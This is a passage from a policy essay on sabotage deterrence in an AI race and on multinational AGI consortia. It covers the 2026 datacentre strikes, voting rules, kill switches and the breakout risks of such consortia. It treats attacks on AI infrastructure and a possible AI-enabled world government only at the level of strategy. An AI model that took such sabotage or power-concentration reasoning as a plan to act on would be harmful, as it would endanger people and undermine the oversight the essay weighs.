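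The United States could also protect the project and continue it, either by spreading training across many sites or by moving it underground and accepting the delay. But Delaney notes that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had, and the US military might then be afraid to use them.

As Hendrycks and Khoja report it, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. In the earlier example with a 5% risk of losing control, racing alone was worth 4.5 and a disabled project −5. If a disabled project is instead worth 0, the same as holding back, racing is worth 4.5 × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the chance of sabotage. This is positive unless sabotage is certain, so the threat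 deters only if sabotage leaves the owner worse off than never having started.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in part, that sabotage would still be useful if it only slowed the project, forced its owner to spend heavily on protection and pushed it towards safer methods. They also doubt that any state would keep going no matter how much the pressure rose. Abecassis expects that damage to the project alone wouldn't be enough pressure, since the prize might be world dominance. He thinks rivals would have to make more dangerous threats, against things outside the project.

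Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its datacentres and hides its progress. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated standoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of attacks do damage, and that such a promise cuts both the chance that China attacks and the chance that the United States backs down afterwards from 60% to 40%. The chance of a damaging attack would fall from 42% to 28%. But the chance of a damaging attack after which the United States doesn't back down would stay at about 17%, because the United States would back down less often after the attacks that still happened.

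The RAND researchers' main worry was that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposals would reduce the danger. Both sides accept that a bid for sole superintelligence could provoke a war by mistake, so critics of the standoff as a policy can still agree that a monopoly project is destabilizing. The critics who undermine that claim are those who think China wouldn't be frightened or wouldn't dare to attack.

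Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse, conceal and harden their own in case the promise is broken. Similarly, his colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring conflict by making American AI more resilient. This is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks's advice to leave projects open to attack, and which approach is better depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. A well-protected project poses little threat if superintelligence comes gradually, but if a recursion could produce it within months, hardening invites the early attack that Hendrycks and his co-authors warn of.

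### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Much of the criticism concerns the analogy with mutual assured destruction. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work:

- An attack crosses a clear red line.
- The victim can see it coming.
- The victim knows who launched it.
- The victim's ability to retaliate survives.
- Retaliation almost certainly succeeds.
- Weapons are unlikely to escape human control.
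- Both sides understand all this.

They find each of these missing or doubtful for AI. Mazarr goes further and argues that the plan inverts Cold War logic. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas under this plan each side would be constantly ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the comparison as a teaching aid and that their case rests on the features of AI itself. This resolves the points about retaliation, but not those about a clear red line, visibility and mutual understanding, because an attacker who strikes first needs these at least as much as one who retaliates.

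A more recent criticism concerns who makes the decisions. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the heads of AI companies decide when to release a model, and that the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. She is writing about American policy rather than sabotage, but the difference also affects deterrence. A foreign government that wants to stop a private laboratory has to frighten the US government into restraining a company. A national monopoly would give China one government to threaten and bargain with, which is perhaps its one stabilizing feature. It would also concentrate power, and Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful as a warning about that.

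### Attacks on datacentres in 2026

Iran and Ukraine both hit datacentres in 2026, in wars that were not about AI. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged. An article from Georgia Tech calls this the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial datacentres in wartime. Iranian state media said the reason was Amazon's support for the US military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). CNN's analysis, in Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), links the vulnerability of datacentres to Iran's wider strategy of responding to military power by inflicting economic damage.

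Iran threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. The project is now reportedly under review, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. So threats may already be influencing where companies build, although Iran was trying to hurt an enemy's partners rather than prevent a superintelligence.

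Ukraine came closer to attacking an AI programme. In October its drones hit three of Yandex's datacentres within four days, then one owned by Sberbank and one serving the social network VKontakte, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's leading AI developers, and the Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers. Reuters, in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, described the strikes as "appearing to target" Russia's AI ambitions.

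President Zelensky gave a different motive, saying that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian datacentres and "We hit back" (Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026)). Russian forces had damaged or destroyed datacentres belonging to at least eight companies since late September. Retaliation explains the timing well, and Russia was too far behind in AI to be near a strategic monopoly.

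The strikes are better evidence about whether sabotage can work. Fortune reported that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage, and that Yandex had practised for losing one datacentre, not three. The sites held about 11% of Russia's datacentre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), and full repairs could take up to six months. Yet most services were running again within about a month. Sanctions may make the chips harder for Russia to replace than the buildings, a problem an American project wouldn't have.

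The October strikes also show that an attack on a nuclear-armed state's datacentres doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. But Russia and Ukraine were already bombing each other's refineries and power stations, so striking datacentres was only a small escalation. A Chinese strike on an American datacentre in peacetime would be a much larger one.

Peacetime sabotage would be the most direct test of the argument. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why, beyond export controls, nobody was already seeing threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Governments may not yet have believed that a rival was close enough to superintelligence. Covert sabotage can also pass for a technical fault or an ordinary break-in, so a lack of public cases would prove little. Delaney notes that strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan, and the wars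 of 2026 suggest the same. China might well find it easier to openly attack a monopoly project during a war over something else than to start a war to stop it.

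## Whether the argument holds against a multinational monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) count an international consortium as one form of the monopoly strategy. They call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory, and compare it to the Baruch Plan of 1946. But they give it one sentence, noting that policymakers have shown less interest in it, and direct the rest of their criticism at the American project.

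Their other remarks on international control are mixed. They advise against the "high control" options in their policy table, which include the Baruch Plan, and prefer looser models such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but doesn't run them. Yet their conclusion allows for "a slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" in a future period of prosperity and détente, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. So they can accept several countries building superintelligence together. They don't say which countries would have to supervise it, though the sabotage argument depends heavily on that.

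### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 and told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining. It would inspect every country, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

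The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had the bomb. It demanded that the plan be rewritten, and the talks had produced no agreement by the time of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that a single monopoly may be much less feasible than partial measures like those the IAEA later enforced. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that such radical schemes can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

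Since the authority never existed, we can't use its history to judge whether a multinational monopoly would be stable. But the failed attempt to create it does show how the order of concessions can prevent such a monopoly from forming. A consortium that asked China to stop training models while American datacentres kept running would face much the same problem.

### Why the missing members matter most

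Rivals have two motives for sabotaging a monopoly AGI project: fear of an uncontrolled AI and fear of domination by whoever controls it. Joining the project removes a country's fear of domination only if that country gets real power over decisions. Countries still outside the project have as much reason to fear domination as before.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if "any" rival finds its project too risky. By that standard, a consortium of thirty democracies could be as exposed to Chinese sabotage as a purely American project. A joint project of just the United States and China might be safer than either, but Russia could still attack it, even with no hope of building a superintelligence itself. The outsiders that matter are those that can do serious damage, and they may not have the best AI.

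### The entente

Dario Amodei has proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI. In the passage that *The Hopium Wars* quotes, the coalition secures its supply chain, scales up quickly and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips. It uses AI to gain military superiority and offers a share of the benefits to countries that support it. Eventually its adversaries are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world" and stop competing. The plan is meant to leave the coalition without outside competitors, though it isn't strictly a monopoly project because the democracies could have many laboratories.

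Tegmark objects that the strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will pursue it too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. Adding democracies to the coalition wouldn't help, because the race would still be against China.

A supporter of the entente could fairly answer that China can't race without chips, and the coalition could well include the countries that dominate the supply chain. But a successful blockade would make the other danger worse. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reasons that an adversary that can't win the race can submit, negotiate or threaten escalating coercion, which might include cyberattacks and strikes. The entente as Amodei describes it offers China terms only once the coalition is too strong to refuse, so Beijing would have good reason to make its threats before then.

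### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has worked out a coalition in much more detail. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The coalition's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

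China could join later, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States wouldn't accept China in that role. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations would need the project's approval, and inspectors would check that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research.

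Votes would follow ownership:

| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any major decision, since everyone else together has only 48% of the votes. To pass one, it would need almost 15 more percentage points and the agreement of at least five other founders. The votes of all eight other founders would bring it to 67%, just above the two-thirds threshold.

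China would have much less influence. If every share carried a vote, all the countries and companies outside the founding group would have 33% of the votes between them, just short of enough to block the founders. Even if China joined and bought every share for sale, the founders could outvote it whenever they agreed.

There may also be a loophole, because companies can own shares but can't vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. Only the rule about six founders would then stop it from passing major decisions alone.

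Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its goals, and when to deploy it. Starting a training run doesn't count as one, although development would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that the plan lets the United States "call the shots day to day".

MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founding country would also keep part of the encrypted model, and decrypting it would require the consent of two-thirds of them.

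### Whether Beijing would see a difference

Belfield gives the best reasons to think a multinational project would be less threatening to China. One leader could secretly order a surprise attack with a national AI, but would find it hard to do so with a jointly run one, because several allies and companies would have to join the plot. A joint project would also have to tell its members when it was training a model and what the risks were, and it could pass some of that information to China. These reasons are theoretical, and Belfield grants that China might still feel threatened.

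The kill switches would reassure China about an AI slipping out of control, because Britain or Japan would have every reason to stop it, and that would protect China too. The switches would not reassure China about an AI that was giving the alliance power over China, because Britain and Japan would have much less reason to stop an AI that was helping their own alliance.

Some features of the plan could make it more alarming than an American project. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to put the coalition decisively ahead. He also wants security good enough to keep outsiders from stealing the models, which would deprive China of its easiest way to catch up.

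MacAskill expects the main benefit of the lead to be time. With no close competitor, the project could pause during an intelligence explosion, and he thinks that even a few months could be hugely valuable. The coalition would therefore be safer partly because its rivals were far behind, but the same lead would frighten them. He acknowledges this problem when he compares his plan with a project under the UN, saying that his is less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict".

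He also uses the threat of sabotage to explain why Washington would accept partners. He suggests that other countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on datacentres or even war if the United States went alone. These threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by sharing. That is a good argument for admitting the countries that make the threats, but it doesn't help with China unless China gets enough power in the project to change its mind, which the voting rules make unlikely.

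Beijing would probably see a coalition's project as slower to act and harder to keep secret than one run by the United States alone, but it would have little reason to expect the resulting balance of power to be different.

### Promises to countries outside

In response, MacAskill proposes making exclusion less painful. Countries that verifiably refrain from frontier training and don't attack members would be in good standing. They would get AI-related trade, part of the profits and cheap access to some of the project's models. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade.

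Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* goes further by proposing a narrower ban. The project would have a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at automating AI research or at other potentially catastrophic capabilities. Outsiders could still build advanced AI for forecasting, policy analysis or negotiation, so they would have less reason to race and more to lose from a conflict. One reader replied that it would be hard to define clearly which AI can do AI research. The ban would also have to cover permitted models later modified to do forbidden work.

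These benefits could matter a lot while the coalition still needed customers and feared retaliation, but they might matter less once it had built a superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first successful project could become a de facto world government. If it did, no court or army could make it keep its promises, and it could choose how much of its profits to pay shareholders.

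Suppose, with invented numbers, that China scores 5 if it accepts the offer and the coalition keeps its word, and −100 if it accepts and the coalition breaks its word. If China attacks the project, it scores −20 because of the risk of war. China should then accept only if it is at least 76% sure that the coalition will keep its word. Doubling the benefits to 10 lowers that figure only to 73%, while doubling the expected harm from an attack, to −40, lowers it to 57%. More generous terms would therefore do little to persuade a government that feared for its survival.

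There are still reasons to believe the promises. A coalition with a superintelligence might be so rich that keeping them would cost almost nothing. Several governments would also have to agree before the project could change the limits on its AI's goals. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, and nobody knows whether they will.

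Past treaties aren't very reassuring either. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Hendrycks and his co-authors use as a model for preserving the standoff. MacAskill's proposed treaty is meant to be temporary, with new arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Outsiders could then have to renegotiate their guarantees when the project was strongest.

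A guarantee would be more convincing if the coalition gave China something irrevocable before the project succeeded. A working kill switch in Beijing might qualify, as long as the coalition couldn't bypass it or run a copy of the AI elsewhere. China could also help write and inspect the limits on the AI's goals. But China would then share control of the project, so it would hardly be an outsider.

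### A project open to every major power

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a multinational consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The United States and China could champion it together, every other country could join, and its laboratory might be in a neutral place such as Singapore.

Its members would forbid anyone else to train a model using more than a set amount of computing. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ calculations, a thousand times lower than MacAskill's threshold. Cloud companies would block training runs above it, and members would withhold AI chips and the equipment to make them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

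The researchers would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They could wait because nobody else would be allowed to overtake them.

If China had a real share of control, its motive for sabotage would be much weaker. It wouldn't expect the project to serve an American bid for dominance, and it could help decide how much risk to accept. But membership alone might not be enough. Hausenloy and colleagues note that admitting everyone conflicts with keeping the research secure, and suggest broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced work. A country that only observed the ban would still have to trust the countries doing the secret research.

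Members could also break the agreement and build their own AI. They would know what the project had learned, including ways to get the same capability from smaller models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a secret project would need one twenty-seventh as much. Scher and colleagues also expect China and the United States each to assume the other is hiding chips. Each might then start a secret project as a precaution, or attack a harmless site.

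They would rather halt superintelligence development, possibly for decades, and they treat a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the ban. Their plan also has a breakout problem, because a country that kept its chips could resume development quickly. But there would be no shared frontier laboratory for a member to steal from or seize.

Enforcing the ban brings back the threat of force. Hausenloy and colleagues leave the ban's political feasibility and detailed enforcement rules to others. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the forbidden project if those failed. Against a small country, that might be frightening but wouldn't set great powers against each other. Against China or the United States, it would be the same kind of attack that critics of a national monopoly fear, except that the attackers would be acting under a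 treaty.

The members would also have to agree on who could stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend joint off-switches. A switch that any major power could use would be the most reassuring, since no power would need to bomb a laboratory it could turn off, but it would also invite blackmail. If each of five powers had an independent 5% chance per year of stopping the project over an unrelated quarrel, the chance of at least one stoppage each year would be about 23%. Requiring a majority vote would make the project more reliable, but a power that expected to lose the vote would again have a reason to consider sabotage.

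A state could also leave MAGIC. Finke, writing about agreements to limit AI more generally, recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier datacentre so far took about that long. If MAGIC had such a rule, a departing member could use the notice period to prepare its own project, and the others would have four months to decide whether to stop it.

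Finke also warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single signatory. Even a founding member might then lose the ability to restrain it, and would have reason to act before that happened. Finke thinks governments would be unlikely to create such a body. If they did, they would probably insist on keeping the power to halt it, even if that meant frequent delays.
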